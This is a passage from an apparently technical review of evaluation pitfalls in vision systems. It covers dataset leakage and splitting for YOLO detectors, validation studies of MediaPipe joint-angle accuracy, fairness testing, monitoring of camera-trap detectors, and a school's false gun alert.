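Two identical images have a similarity of 1. The team counted pairs at 0.98 or above as identical and pairs from 0.95 to 0.98 as near-identical. These thresholds produce almost no false matches but miss many real ones. In a trial on copies that the team had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered, the lower threshold caught only 16%, so the audit's figures are minimum estimates.

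Every collection contained some leakage. About 3% of the photographs in COCO's 2017 validation set, on which developers usually report YOLO scores, had a near-identical counterpart among COCO's other images. LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images used to pretrain large models, contained copies or near-copies of 4.6% of the COCO images tested and 10.7% of those from OpenImages, another detection benchmark.

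To measure the effect on scores, Ramos and colleagues tested a LAION-pretrained network on ImageNet's validation photographs. It correctly classified 67.7% of the photographs with near-identical copies in LAION, but only 53.5% of those without. Some of this gap may arise because photographs that circulate widely online are easier to recognise. The overall score was 54.2%, so the copies raised it by less than a percentage point.

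Copies can also lower a score. The team found identical images in ImageNet's training and validation sets, and nearly all of them had a different label in each set. A ResNet-50 got only 29% of these right, and leaving out all the identical images raised its overall accuracy from 80.4% to 81.2%. The model may have memorized the training labels, but images given two different labels are probably also harder to classify.

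Leakage changes the overall score by about a point in large collections of unrelated photographs, but it can affect scores much more in specialised datasets. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, checked two datasets for finding people from the air. In HIT-UAV, a set of thermal drone images, they used the frame numbers to identify 39 blocks of recording, all of which had frames in both the published training and test sets. Their small detector found 32.7% of the people with the published split and 12.3% when they held out whole blocks. They call this comparison exploratory, partly because they had tuned the detector on some frames from the held-out blocks.

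Their second dataset was a repackaged version of HERIDAL, which contains photographs from mountain search exercises. Of its 103 test images, 66 were exact copies of training images. Comparing file checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, finds such copies in seconds. Venkat and Anjali had already decided to keep all images from a location on the same side of their own split, so the duplicates changed their scores by less than a point.

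### Different drives down the same street

Separating the recordings isn't always enough. nuScenes is a dataset of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, and its developers put each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set. That prevents the same car from appearing in the same position in both, so the test is fair for car detectors. But researchers also use nuScenes to test networks that map lane lines, kerbs and crossings from camera images. These features don't move between drives, so a network can be tested on the same ones it saw in training.

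*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that 85.5% of nuScenes test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities. A network can therefore score well by recognising a building and reproducing the map it learned for that spot, without working out the road layout from the image. Some methods lost more than 45 points of mAP on new splits that separate the training and test areas geographically. Some conclusions about which designs work best also changed.

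A YOLO user with fixed cameras can have a similar problem. If the same forklift stands in the same corner of a warehouse for weeks, images from different days still show the same object against the same wall.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO/PAS 8800, a standard for the safety of AI in road vehicles, requires independence between datasets. The paper lists two common violations: splitting consecutive video frames between training and test sets, and taking all the data from the same streets.

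Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers at a car manufacturer, who generally knew about leakage but tended to discover it through odd results rather than with dedicated tools. Leakage that raises a score from 60 to 75 probably wouldn't make anyone suspicious, though a score of 99.9 might.

### How to split a small dataset

A sound split keeps related images together, and which images count as related depends on how the team will use the detector. Jahan and colleagues' pretrained networks were nearly perfect on new objects from the same region, but their accuracy was 15 to 22 points lower on photographs from Dhaka. The steps are:

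1. Decide what will be new when the detector is in use, such as the day, the person, the site or the camera.
2. Record that information for every image before cutting videos into frames. If it is missing, reconstruct the groups from timestamps or by clustering, and check them by eye.
3. Search for exact copies with checksums and for near-copies with a tool such as CLIP. If two groups share images, or the same person appears in both, merge them.
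4. Assign whole groups to training, validation and testing, starting with the largest so that the classes stay balanced.
5. Only then create rotated, darkened or otherwise altered versions of the training images. If the team does this first, versions of one photograph can end up on both sides.
6. Choose the model, the settings and the confidence threshold on the validation groups, and use the test groups once at the end.

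Say a team films cows on three days at each of four farms and labels 50 frames from each day's recording, for a total of 600. A random split would almost certainly put frames from all 12 recordings in both the training and the test set. The table shows two better splits.

| What will be new | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day | First day at all four farms (200 frames) | Second day (200) | Third day (200) |
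| The farm | Farms A and B (300) | Farm C (150) | Farm D (150) |

The first split suits a detector that will be used only on these four farms. The second suits one that the team wants to sell to other farms, because the first split would probably give that detector too high a score.

### When too few images are left for testing

The second split keeps half the frames out of training, even though data is scarce. Its result also depends on a single farm, which might be unusually easy or difficult.

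Leave-one-site-out testing largely solves this. The team trains four detectors, each on two farms, with a third farm for validation and the fourth for testing. The test farm is different each time, so every frame is used for testing once. If the four scores were 82, 79, 80 and 47, the average would be 72, but the 47 would be more useful because it shows that the detector can fail badly on an unfamiliar farm. The 600 test frames still represent only four farms, in the same way that many frames from a few clips carry little more information than a few images.

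The results of Jahan and colleagues show how much scores can depend on which objects are tested. They divided their 172 objects into five groups and tested on each in turn. The pretrained networks' scores fell to between 89.0 and 93.8 on the fifth group, mainly because it happened to include three of the five hardest objects. The best network scored 98.8 over all five groups, with a 95% range of 94.5 to 99.4 when the team calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole objects instead of single photographs.

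Testing on several sites also shows whether a confidence threshold set at one site works at others. Venkat and Anjali set thresholds for YOLO11n at one location to allow a fixed number of false alarms per image. At new locations, the model produced 1.7 to 3.4 times that number.

The main drawback is computing time, since the model must be trained once per site. Grimmer and colleagues needed 2.3 hours to train YOLOv8n and 21.5 hours to train YOLO11m on an old graphics card. Four runs would take about 9 hours for YOLOv8n and 86 for YOLO11m. Leaving out each of their 53 clusters in turn would take about 47 days with YOLO11m, but combining the clusters into five groups would cut this to four and a half days. With a dataset of a few hundred images, a run may take only half an hour, so computing time is a weak reason to skip the test.

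After testing, the team would normally train a final detector on all four farms. That leaves no unused farm to test it on, so the average of 72 only estimates how well it will do on other farms. The estimate is probably a little low, because each tested detector was trained on just two farms. A team that has filmed on only one farm can't make such an estimate, however it splits the images, until it films on a second.

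## Measurement studies: MediaPipe compared with reference instruments

Tests on labelled images show how often a body tracker puts a landmark near the right place, but a physiotherapist who films a patient after knee surgery needs to know how many degrees the measured knee angle is off. Researchers can find this error by measuring the same movement with MediaPipe and with an instrument they trust more. In such comparisons, MediaPipe's average error is often between 5 and 10 degrees, but a few readings can be off by around 100 degrees, and the published average depends heavily on whether the researchers included them.

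### From landmarks to joint angles

MediaPipe outputs points, so the user's own program has to calculate the angle. With H, K and A as the positions of the hip, knee and ankle, the angle at the knee is:

angle = arccos( (H − K) · (A − K) / (|H − K| × |A − K|) )

Clinicians usually subtract this from 180°, so that a straight leg counts as 0° and a larger number means a more bent knee.

Zhang, Liu and Xiao (2026), in *A No-Code Toolchain for Validating Wearable Motion Sensing Systems*, point out that the original BlazePose paper reports only the share of correct landmarks, not errors in joint angles. Joint angles can have large errors even when every landmark counts as correct. For a 50 cm torso, the developers' test allows a landmark to be off by 10 cm. If the hip point is off by that much at right angles to a 40 cm thigh, and the knee and ankle points are exact, the thigh appears tilted by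 arctan(10/40), or about 14°, and the knee angle is wrong by the same amount. If the ankle point is also 10 cm off, in the direction that adds to the error, and the lower leg is also 40 cm long, the knee angle is wrong by about 28°.

Errors along the thigh don't change the measured angle, so most readings will be more accurate than this. But to keep the error from the hip point under 5°, the point must be within about 3.5 cm of its true position, measured perpendicular to the thigh. This is a much stricter test than the one in the BlazePose paper.

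### The instruments and the statistics

Four kinds of reference are common:

- A goniometer is a hinged protractor that an examiner holds against the joint. It works only while the person keeps still.
- In hand-annotated video, a person marks the joints on a chosen frame and software calculates the angle. This works for moving people, but it uses a flat image, just as the tracker does.
- Body sensors on the thigh and lower leg contain accelerometers and gyroscopes, from which software estimates how each segment turns.
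- In marker-based motion capture, several cameras around the room follow reflective markers on the body in three dimensions. This is the usual laboratory standard, although markers shift when skin or clothing moves.

The simplest statistics use the difference between the two readings, tracker minus reference. The bias is the average difference. The limits of agreement show how far single readings scatter around it:

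limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

If the differences follow a bell curve, about 95% of them fall between these limits. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference. It therefore combines bias and scatter in one number and gives large errors extra weight.

Many studies emphasise correlation instead. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two sets of readings follow a straight line, but not whether the readings match. For example, a tracker that reads every angle exactly 10° too high still has a correlation of 1 with the true angles.

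The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is stricter. In the version for absolute agreement, it is the share of all variation in the readings that comes from real differences in angle:

ICC = σ²_angle / (σ²_angle + σ²_method + σ²_error)

Here σ²_method is the variance from a constant offset between the two methods, and σ²_error is the variance from random error. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

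The ICC also has a weakness, because it depends on how much the true angles vary. For a tracker with no offset and a random error of 5° (a variance of 25), the ICC is 400 / 425, or 0.94, if the true angles have a standard deviation of 20°. If their standard deviation is 5°, the ICC falls to 25 / 50, or 0.5, even though the tracker is equally accurate.

### Fifteen people and one phone

The most informative recent study is *Validation of Single-Camera MediaPipe BlazePose for Knee Joint Angle Measurement* (Yue, Gu and Yu, 2026). The team filmed 15 healthy adults aged 20 to 22 from the side, with an iPhone on a tripod 2 metres away at knee height. The participants wore tight clothing and stood in front of a plain wall. The team used the heavy version of BlazePose, the most accurate of the three versions in Google's own tests.

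In the first part, an examiner bent each seated participant's knee to 30°, 60°, 90° and 120°, three times each, using a goniometer to measure the angle. The table shows the results in degrees, with each reading equal to the target angle plus the bias.

| Angle set | Average BlazePose reading | Bias | Limits of agreement | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41.1 | +11.1 | −1.7 to +23.9 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 70.2 | +10.2 | −2.7 to +23.0 | 12.0 |
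| 90 | 85.4 | −4.6 | −39.4 to +30.1 | 18.0 |
| 120 | 109.4 | −10.6 | −39.7 to +18.5 | 18.1 |

BlazePose overestimated small bends and underestimated large ones. The four average readings correlate with the true settings at about 0.99, and the overall bias is only +1.5° because the positive and negative errors cancel. Yet a patient who progressed from 30° to 120° would appear to have gained 68° instead of 90°. Adding or subtracting a constant would not fix this, since it would reduce the error at one end of the range and increase it at the other.

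Some of the error may come from the goniometer reading. The examiner removed the goniometer before filming and didn't measure again afterwards, so any sag in the leg during the five-second hold would appear as BlazePose error.

In the second part, the participants did five squats, stood up from a chair five times and balanced on each leg twice. Two raters independently marked the joints by hand in Kinovea, a video analysis program, guided by reflective markers on the skin or clothing. They chose the frame in which the knee was most bent for squats and standing up, and a steady frame for balancing. Yue and colleagues then compared the average of the two raters' angles with BlazePose's angle at the same moment.

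This gave 210 readings. The team counted 33 of them as detection failures because the hip, knee or ankle had a visibility score below 0.3. The table gives the errors in degrees for the other 177.

| | Squat | Sit-to-stand | Single-leg stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings kept | 71 of 75 | 58 of 75 | 48 of 60 |
| Bias | +6.2 | +6.4 | +2.0 |
| Limits of agreement | −6.5 to +18.8 | −1.8 to +14.7 | −23.4 to +27.4 |
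| Average size of error | 7.1 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| RMSE | 8.8 | 7.6 | 12.9 |
| Pearson's r | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.173 |
| ICC | 0.773 | 0.632 | 0.136 |

The average error size is nearly the same for all three tasks, but the ICC ranges from good to poor. Much of the difference comes from how much the angles varied. A person balancing on one leg keeps the knee almost straight, so the tracker has little real variation to reproduce. A few very large errors probably also contribute, because the stance readings have the largest RMSE and the widest limits. The raised leg may have hidden the standing one, or the landmarks may have landed on the wrong leg, but the study didn't test either explanation.

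BlazePose overestimated knee bend by about 6° during squats and standing up. In a clinic, this error could make a stiff knee look more mobile than it is.

When all 177 readings are pooled, the ICC is 0.982, which counts as excellent, although no single task reached 0.8. Pooling mixes nearly straight knees with deep squats, and the angles then vary so widely that an error of 7° barely lowers the ICC. Yue and colleagues warn against using the pooled ICC as a headline result, but a study that reported only that figure would look far better than theirs.

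Agreement between the two raters doesn't establish how accurate the reference is. Their overall ICC was 0.999, but both worked from the same flat image and would make the same mistake about a leg turned towards the camera. They agreed less well on standing up, where their angles differed by 3.1° on average, so some of the disagreement between MediaPipe and the reference for that movement comes from the reference.

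### What the confidence cutoff removed

The table shows the ICC for each task without a cutoff, with the one in the main analysis and with a stricter one.

| | No cutoff | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings available | 210 | 177 | 158 |
| Squat | 0.428 | 0.773 | 0.770 |
| Sit-to-stand | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.670 |
| Single-leg stance | 0.119 | 0.136 | 0.204 |

For squats, the cutoff removed only four readings, but keeping them raised the RMSE from 8.78° to 25.43°. The size of those four errors follows from the two figures:

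√( (75 × 25.43² − 71 × 8.78²) / 4 ) ≈ 104°

The rejected readings were therefore off by about 100°. Since the knees were bent by around 113°, BlazePose must have reported nearly straight legs at the bottom of a squat. The program still returned an angle each time, and only the visibility score indicated a possible error.

For sit-to-stand, by contrast, the cutoff removed 17 readings, almost a quarter, for a small gain in ICC. Some of the removed readings may have been usable. Fifteen of them came from three participants, who had no sit-to-stand readings left. A patient like them would get no result from the test, however low the average error is for everyone else.

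Yue and colleagues also set the cutoff after looking at the data. Their interim analysis of the first six participants, on 16 April 2026, kept all 84 readings. The cutoff of 0.3 first appeared in the analysis of 27 April, and they found no calibration or written reason for the number. They report this and give results for other cutoffs, with 0.3 and 0.5 leading to nearly the same result for squats. Even so, researchers who choose a cutoff after seeing the errors can make a tracker look better than it will be in use.

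Reliability dropped after the first six participants, an example of distribution shift within a single laboratory. Only 2 of their 84 readings fell below 0.3, compared with 31 of 126 for the other nine people. A pilot study that stopped after six people would have reported a failure rate of about 2% instead of 16%. The phone and recording format stayed the same, and a change of frame rate came too early to explain the drop. The team hadn't recorded the lighting, focus and exact camera position fully enough to find the cause.

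Four participants returned for a second session three to four weeks later, and 21 of the 56 readings from that session fell below the cutoff. The differences between BlazePose and Kinovea barely matched those from the first session, with an ICC of 0.094. A clinic therefore can't assume that it can measure a patient's offset once and subtract it from later readings, though this ICC estimate is very rough with only four people.

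The returning participants also allowed a test closer to how an app would work, with no human rater to pick the right frame. The program searched each video for the most extreme knee angle, with no confidence cutoff, and results from the two sessions differed by 34.7° on average. This method is risky because one badly misplaced landmark in any of hundreds of frames can produce the most extreme value. Rejecting low-confidence frames and requiring the angle to persist over several neighbouring frames could reduce the problem.

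### Flexibility tests with the failures removed

Results look better when people hold still and researchers remove the failures by eye. *Reliability and Validity of AI-Based Pose Estimation Algorithms for Assessing Lower-Limb Flexibility* (Okuno, Ishida and colleagues, 2026) compares MediaPipe, OpenPose and HRNet, another pose network, with a physiotherapist's measurements. The researchers photographed 20 healthy volunteers, with an average age of 24, in three standard flexibility tests. The table gives the MediaPipe results in degrees.

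| Test | Photographs kept | Bias | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active knee extension (back of the thigh) | 113 of 120 | +3.2 | −5.5 to +12.0 |
| Modified Thomas test (front of the thigh) | 117 of 120 | −0.1 | −8.9 to +8.7 |
| Weight-bearing lunge (ankle) | 116 of 120 | −6.5 | −10.1 to −2.9 |

These limits are much narrower than those for seated knees at 90° and 120° in the knee study, partly because Okuno and colleagues checked every photograph and excluded those in which the software had swapped left and right or clearly misplaced a landmark. For MediaPipe, they excluded 14 of 360 photographs. They call the result a best-case estimate. Someone measuring their own flexibility at home would have to notice such mistakes without help.

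The lunge shows most clearly that readings can correlate strongly with a reference and still be wrong. MediaPipe's readings explained at least 80% of the variation in the physiotherapist's, a correlation of about 0.9 or more. But both limits of agreement were negative, so nearly every reading was too low.

OpenPose and HRNet had almost the same bias, which suggests that it comes from what the methods measure. The physiotherapist calculated the ankle angle from the height of the knee and the distance from the wall to the heel, while the trackers use a point at the ankle, which is further forward than the heel. The conventional methods also disagreed with each other. The average angle was 54° with a digital inclinometer on the shin, 49° with the distance method, 48° when a human marked the same photographs, and 43° with MediaPipe. With the inclinometer as the reference, MediaPipe's bias would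 have been about −11°.

A stable bias does little harm if a coach only wants to know whether an athlete's ankle has become more flexible. It matters when the coach compares the reading with a published cutoff for injury risk, since an athlete at 45° by the usual method might score 39° with MediaPipe.

Tracking changes depends more on random error. For the active knee extension test, the smallest change Okuno and colleagues could reliably tell from noise was 10.7° with MediaPipe and 5.0° with a goniometer. A 7° gain from stretching would therefore register as a real improvement on the goniometer but could be noise with MediaPipe.

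### Two cameras and patients with back problems

Few studies have tested MediaPipe on patients. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Degenerative Lumbar Disease with Markerless 3D Motion Capture*, asked ten people with worn lower spines and 11 healthy people to stand up and sit down five times as fast as they could. They filmed from the front with two phones 40 cm apart and combined the two sets of landmarks into 3D positions. The reference was an 11-camera motion capture system.

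Correlations between the two systems were high, from 0.84 to 0.99 in the patients. But the patients' ankle positions were off by up to 54.6 mm (RMSE) front to back. Almost all of this was a constant shift of 53.5 mm, which doesn't affect correlation. If the lower leg is vertical and 40 cm long, and the other points are correct, a shift of that size changes the knee angle by nearly 8°. Sideways errors were much smaller, as little as 7.9 mm at the knee.

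The camera arrangement probably explains why depth was the weak direction. With two parallel cameras, a small sideways disagreement between the two views turns into a larger error in distance:

depth error ≈ sideways disagreement × distance to the person / distance between the cameras

When a person is 3 metres away and the cameras are 40 cm apart, a disagreement of 1 cm causes a depth error of 7.5 cm. Moving the cameras further apart would reduce the error, but Huang and colleagues wanted a set-up simple enough for a clinic or a home.

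The phones and the motion capture system also had no shared clock, so the researchers lined up the recordings by trying several starting times and keeping the one with the lowest average error. This is a reasonable way to fix a timing problem, but it also removes some of the tracker's own error, so the true error may be slightly higher than reported.

The patients moved their hips less than the healthy group when standing up (38° compared with 65°). Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that MediaPipe can detect the effects of the disease. However, the patients were 70 years old on average and the healthy participants 27, so age alone could account for much of the difference. The study also compared MediaPipe's positions with the reference system, but not its joint angles. The reported hip speed of 0.14 degrees per second for the healthy group can't be right, because a hip that turns 65°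 in well under two seconds moves hundreds of times faster.

### Clothing and camera angle

In home tests, people's clothing could affect the measurements. *Validation of Human Pose Estimation and Human Mesh Recovery* (Armstrong, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025) compared MediaPipe's knee angles with those from body sensors and marker-based motion capture. Ten healthy adults were recorded in tight clothes and again in jeans and sweatshirts while they did squats, squatted to a box and stood up from a chair. The study found no statistically significant difference in the range of motion and concluded that MediaPipe is a good option for clinics.

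The paired t-test that Armstrong and colleagues used can't support this, because it only checks whether the average difference is zero. If a tracker is 15° too high for half the participants and 15° too low for the rest, the average difference is zero and the test detects nothing. It also misses differences when there are too few participants. For the squat to a box in tight clothing, they report a t-value of 6.6 and a p-value of 0.095 for the left knee, which are consistent only if the test had two pairs of measurements. In the example they plot for this movement, MediaPipe's angles start and end about 15° below those of both reference systems.

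The result for clothing is just as hard to interpret. MediaPipe's average error against motion capture was smaller in loose clothes, but the reflective markers were on the clothes in that condition, which made the motion capture less accurate too. The smaller error is therefore weak evidence that jeans don't matter. The body sensors were on the skin in both conditions and make a better comparison, though with so few people any difference would be uncertain.

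Armstrong and colleagues filmed from the front and the side but don't report accuracy separately for each view. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dill and others, who found that the accuracy of MediaPipe's 3D estimates depends strongly on the camera angle and the exercise.

A joint angle measured in a two-dimensional image depends on the camera's direction, even if every landmark is placed perfectly. In a squat where the thigh and lower leg each slope at 45°, the knee is bent by 90°, and a camera directly to the side shows the full 90°. If the camera is turned 30° towards the front, horizontal distances shrink to 87% of their length (cos 30°) and the knee appears bent by only about 82°, an error of 8°. A person setting up a phone at home could easily be 30° off without seeing anything wrong on the screen.

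The better results mostly come from studies of young, healthy people holding a pose side-on to the camera, and from studies that remove failures before calculating error. Errors grow when people move quickly, when one limb hides another or when MediaPipe has to estimate depth. Whether age and illness add error is still unclear, because the patients in these studies also differed from the healthy participants in other ways.

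### Missing hands and missing landmarks

In some applications, missing landmarks are a bigger problem than inaccurate ones. *Evaluation of Pose Estimation Systems for Sign Language Translation* counted how often trackers missed a hand in 20 videos of German Sign Language interpreters. The study treated a hand as missing if at least half its points had a confidence of zero, and included only frames in which the person was signing.

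| | Left hand missing | Right hand missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MediaPipe | 20.2% | 23.6% | 8.8% |
| OpenPose | 8.4% | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| OpenPifPaf | 67.7% | 59.2% | 40.6% |

When MediaPipe lost a hand, it lost all of that hand's points at once. If the two hands disappeared independently, both would be missing in about 4.8% of frames (0.202 × 0.236). The actual figure is nearly twice that, so the hands tend to disappear together. This may happen when they cross or move fast, which could be when they carry the meaning of a sign.

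The translation software received zeros in place of the missing coordinates. It still produced a sentence and did not indicate that a hand had been missing from part of the input. With MediaPipe, the translations scored 10.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With SDPose, the best tracker, they scored 11.7. Both scores are low, so the tracker was far from the only problem.

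A tracker can report both hands in every frame and produce smooth movement but still be inaccurate. SMPLest-X supplied both hands in every frame, but it got none of 15 signs with overlapping hands or arms right. MediaPipe got 11 right, and Sapiens, a large and slow model, got all 15. MediaPipe and SMPLest-X produced the steadiest landmarks of the eight trackers, but SMPLest-X's hand shapes were stiff and wrong, so a user who judges a tracker by how steady the skeleton looks on the screen could choose badly.

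MBaye, Kinger and Goodwin (2026), in *PRISM*, found a similar gap in recordings of six autistic people aged 12 to 20 who rocked their bodies or flapped their hands or arms in laboratories and classrooms. Across 1,404 episodes, MediaPipe's confidence reached 0.5 for a median of 73.8% of landmarks. Calculating speed requires a landmark in two consecutive frames, and a median of 73.3% of these pairs were usable.

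These figures measure coverage rather than accuracy, because a confidence score above or below 0.5 doesn't establish whether a landmark is in the right place. The videos had about four to six frames per second, which could have made tracking harder, since MediaPipe uses each frame to set the search area for the next. MBaye and colleagues also ran a YOLO11 pose model on the same episodes and got 64.2%, but they warn that the two models' confidence scales aren't comparable, so the result doesn't show that MediaPipe is the better tracker.

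Even with complete coverage, a tracker that has no landmarks on the fingers can produce identical data for two people who move their fingers very differently. MBaye and colleagues therefore measure movement across the whole outline of the body, and present this as an addition to landmarks.

For all these uses, an error figure means little without the share of readings it is based on. A team that reports an average error of 7° should also report how many readings it rejected, by what rule, and whether the rejections came from a few people or were spread evenly. Filling the gaps with zeros or the last known position hides the rejections from later users of the data.

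### When MediaPipe becomes the reference

Some engineers now use MediaPipe to check other instruments. Zhang and colleagues built a program for people who design clothes with sewn-in movement sensors. A designer films someone wearing the garment, MediaPipe supplies the joint angles, and the program trains a small network to predict those angles from the sensor readings. The program labels MediaPipe's angles as the ground truth.

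The garment's score then measures only how well it reproduces MediaPipe. Zhang and colleagues cite Lafayette and others, who compared MediaPipe with motion capture and found that its angles were off by 8.57° on average. Suppose a garment differs from MediaPipe by 5° on average, and MediaPipe is off by 8.57° on the same movements. The garment's true average error could be anywhere from 3.57° to 13.57°, depending on whether the two errors cancel or add up. An accurate garment could therefore score worse than one that has learned MediaPipe's mistakes.

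Zhang and colleagues accept that the angles aren't clinical measurements and recommend the program only for comparing versions of a garment under the same conditions. The program displays the tracking confidence for each joint, so a designer can avoid drawing conclusions from the angle of, for example, an elbow that the camera couldn't see.

### Tests by skin tone, age and disability

None of these studies is large enough to show whether MediaPipe works equally well for different groups of people. Google published its own figures by region, gender and skin tone, but independent tests have mostly examined other trackers.

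Sony AI's *Exposing Limitations in Fairness Evaluations* (2023) tested OpenPose, MoveNet and PoseNet, but not MediaPipe. The researchers labelled the apparent gender, age and skin tone of people in 657 COCO photographs. Men were about twice as common as women, and people with lighter skin were more than ten times as common as people with darker skin. Only 17 of the photographs showed women with darker skin.

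All three trackers performed better on some groups than others. OpenPose and MoveNet did better on men, while PoseNet did better on women. Because the groups were unequal in size, the researchers repeated the comparison 100 times, each time drawing the same number of photographs from each group. The gaps by gender and age stayed similar. For skin tone, with 57 photographs per group, OpenPose and MoveNet could do much better on either group depending on which photographs were drawn, so a single test of that size could appear to show a bias in either direction.

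Software can't easily supply the missing labels. When Sony AI compared automatic guesses with human labels, the two differed on age and gender for more than 30% of the images and on skin tone for up to 70%.

In 2025 Sony AI released a dataset designed for such tests, FHIBE (the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark). It has about 10,000 images of nearly 2,000 people, who consented to take part and reported their own age and ancestry. The dataset includes labelled body points, but Sony's published results for pose models don't include MediaPipe. Another team could match these points to BlazePose's landmarks and test whether BlazePose is equally accurate for different groups. This wouldn't measure how large the errors in joint angles are.

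There is even less evidence on disability. Sony AI found no widely used pose dataset suitable for comparing people with and without disabilities. The recordings of autistic participants have no comparison group, and the back patients also differed from the healthy group in age. A useful study would compare MediaPipe with motion capture in people who use wheelchairs, walking frames or prostheses and in people of the same age who don't, and would count the failed readings in both groups.

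## Deployed systems: incidents, field reports and monitoring without labels

Once a detector is in use, people don't normally label the images it processes, so they can't calculate its error rate. They learn about its mistakes when they check some of the output by hand or when something goes wrong in public. Researchers have developed ways to estimate accuracy without labels, but these work much better on artificially damaged images than on images from a new hospital or camera site.

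### A wildlife detector and its users

Ecologists study wild animals with camera traps, which take a photograph when something moves in front of them. Many of the photographs are empty, because moving grass can set off the camera. MegaDetector is a free detector that finds animals, people and vehicles in these photographs, and its recent versions are YOLO models. Ecologists mainly use it to remove the empty photographs, and leave people or other software to identify the species.

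Microsoft's *Existing Collaborators* lists organisations that use MegaDetector, including the Arizona Department of Environmental Quality and the Northern Alberta chapter of the Canadian Parks and Wilderness Society. It covers only organisations that gave permission or have written publicly about using the detector. The developers say in the MegaDetector user guide that they don't know who is using it unless users get in touch. They therefore can't learn about failures that users don't notice or don't report.

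The detector's accuracy at a particular site probably depends on how far from the camera the animals pass, how dense the vegetation is and which species live there, so a long list of users doesn't establish it. The developers' introduction to MegaDetector for ecologists includes questions for new collaborators to help judge whether the tools suit a project. Users still have to check the results from their own cameras.

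Most users review their photographs in Timelapse, a free program for camera-trap images, according to its website. If they look only at photographs with boxes, they will catch the false alarms but not the missed animals, which are in the photographs that the detector marked as empty and that users hoped to skip.

A random sample from that pile is enough for a rough check. Suppose a project has 100,000 photographs. The detector marks 78,000 as empty, and the user finds animals in 19,000 of the rest. The user checks 300 random photographs from the empty pile and finds no animals. With 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the pile, or 780 photographs, contains an animal, so the detector found at least 19,000 / 19,780, or 96%, of the photographs with animals.

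This may be good enough for counting deer, but if a lynx passed the cameras only ten times, all ten photographs could still be in the "empty" pile. The check can also miss a problem at one site. With 30 cameras, the sample includes only about ten photographs from each. If one in ten of a camera's "empty" photographs contains an animal, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all ten sampled photographs really are empty. A user who wants to compare sites needs a larger sample from each camera, especially from any that point in an unusual direction or have a dirty lens.

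Mistakes like these are fairly easy to correct, because the user can keep all the photographs and search them again with a lower confidence threshold. Searching again later doesn't help when the detector has to trigger an immediate response.

### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed and searched four students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and found no weapon. A gun detector made by Omnilert had raised an alert about one of the students, a 16-year-old who had been eating a bag of Doritos.

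According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the system issued the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. At 7:17, the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23.

The state's Inspector General for Education investigated. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image, which could make a user overlook the cancellation. The principal told investigators that they noticed the cancellation only after speaking to the police. The students' lawsuit instead alleges that the principal overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. No court has ruled on the allegations.

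It also isn't clear what the detector mistook for a gun. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, but the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of the student's hand caused the alert. Omnilert says its software first finds a body and then searches for a gun close to it, so small objects in people's hands may be a common source of false alarms. The company also writes that visual gun detection relies on convolutional neural networks, a category that includes YOLO and many other detectors. Neither description identifies the model, so the case is evidence about visual detectors in general, not about YOLO.

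IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that the students' complaint alleges the alert had a confidence rating of 90%. One wrong alert can't show that this number was misleading, because even a perfectly calibrated detector would be wrong in one out of ten alerts at 90%. Checking the scores would require knowing how many of the other alerts at that level were correct.

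The school system has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, the Banner reports. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents the inspector general's finding as 99% false positives, but an alert that needs no police response could still be a correct detection, such as one of a security guard's own pistol.

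One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Spread over the 9,500 cameras in the inspector general's report, that would be one false alert per camera about every 790 days. That rate might suit someone with a single camera, but with so many cameras and so few guns, nearly all the alerts staff handle would be false. The network's own false alarm rate is probably higher, because Omnilert's staff check images before they forward them.

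CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert and the school superintendent both said the system had worked as intended. This reasonably describes the software, which Omnilert designed to send doubtful images to people, who recognised the mistake. But 15 people received the alert, and one of them acted on it after others had cancelled it. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year.

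An Omnilert system has also missed a real gun. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed another student and then himself, and the system raised no alert about his handgun. According to Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble*, Omnilert's chief executive said the weapon was not visible to the cameras. NDTV's *US School Shooting Survivor Sues AI Gun Detection Company* reports that a survivor's lawsuit accuses the company of knowing that camera placement, distance, angle and lighting could prevent detection.

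Reports like these show that an error happened but not how often such errors happen. The Kenwood alert became news because armed police came, unlike the thousands of alerts that staff cancelled without incident. Missed guns are even harder to count. If a student carries a gun past a camera undetected and never fires it, the lack of an alert looks the same as on any other day. Nobody knows how many guns passed the cameras, so the miss rate can't be calculated.

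### The compromise of the Ultralytics package

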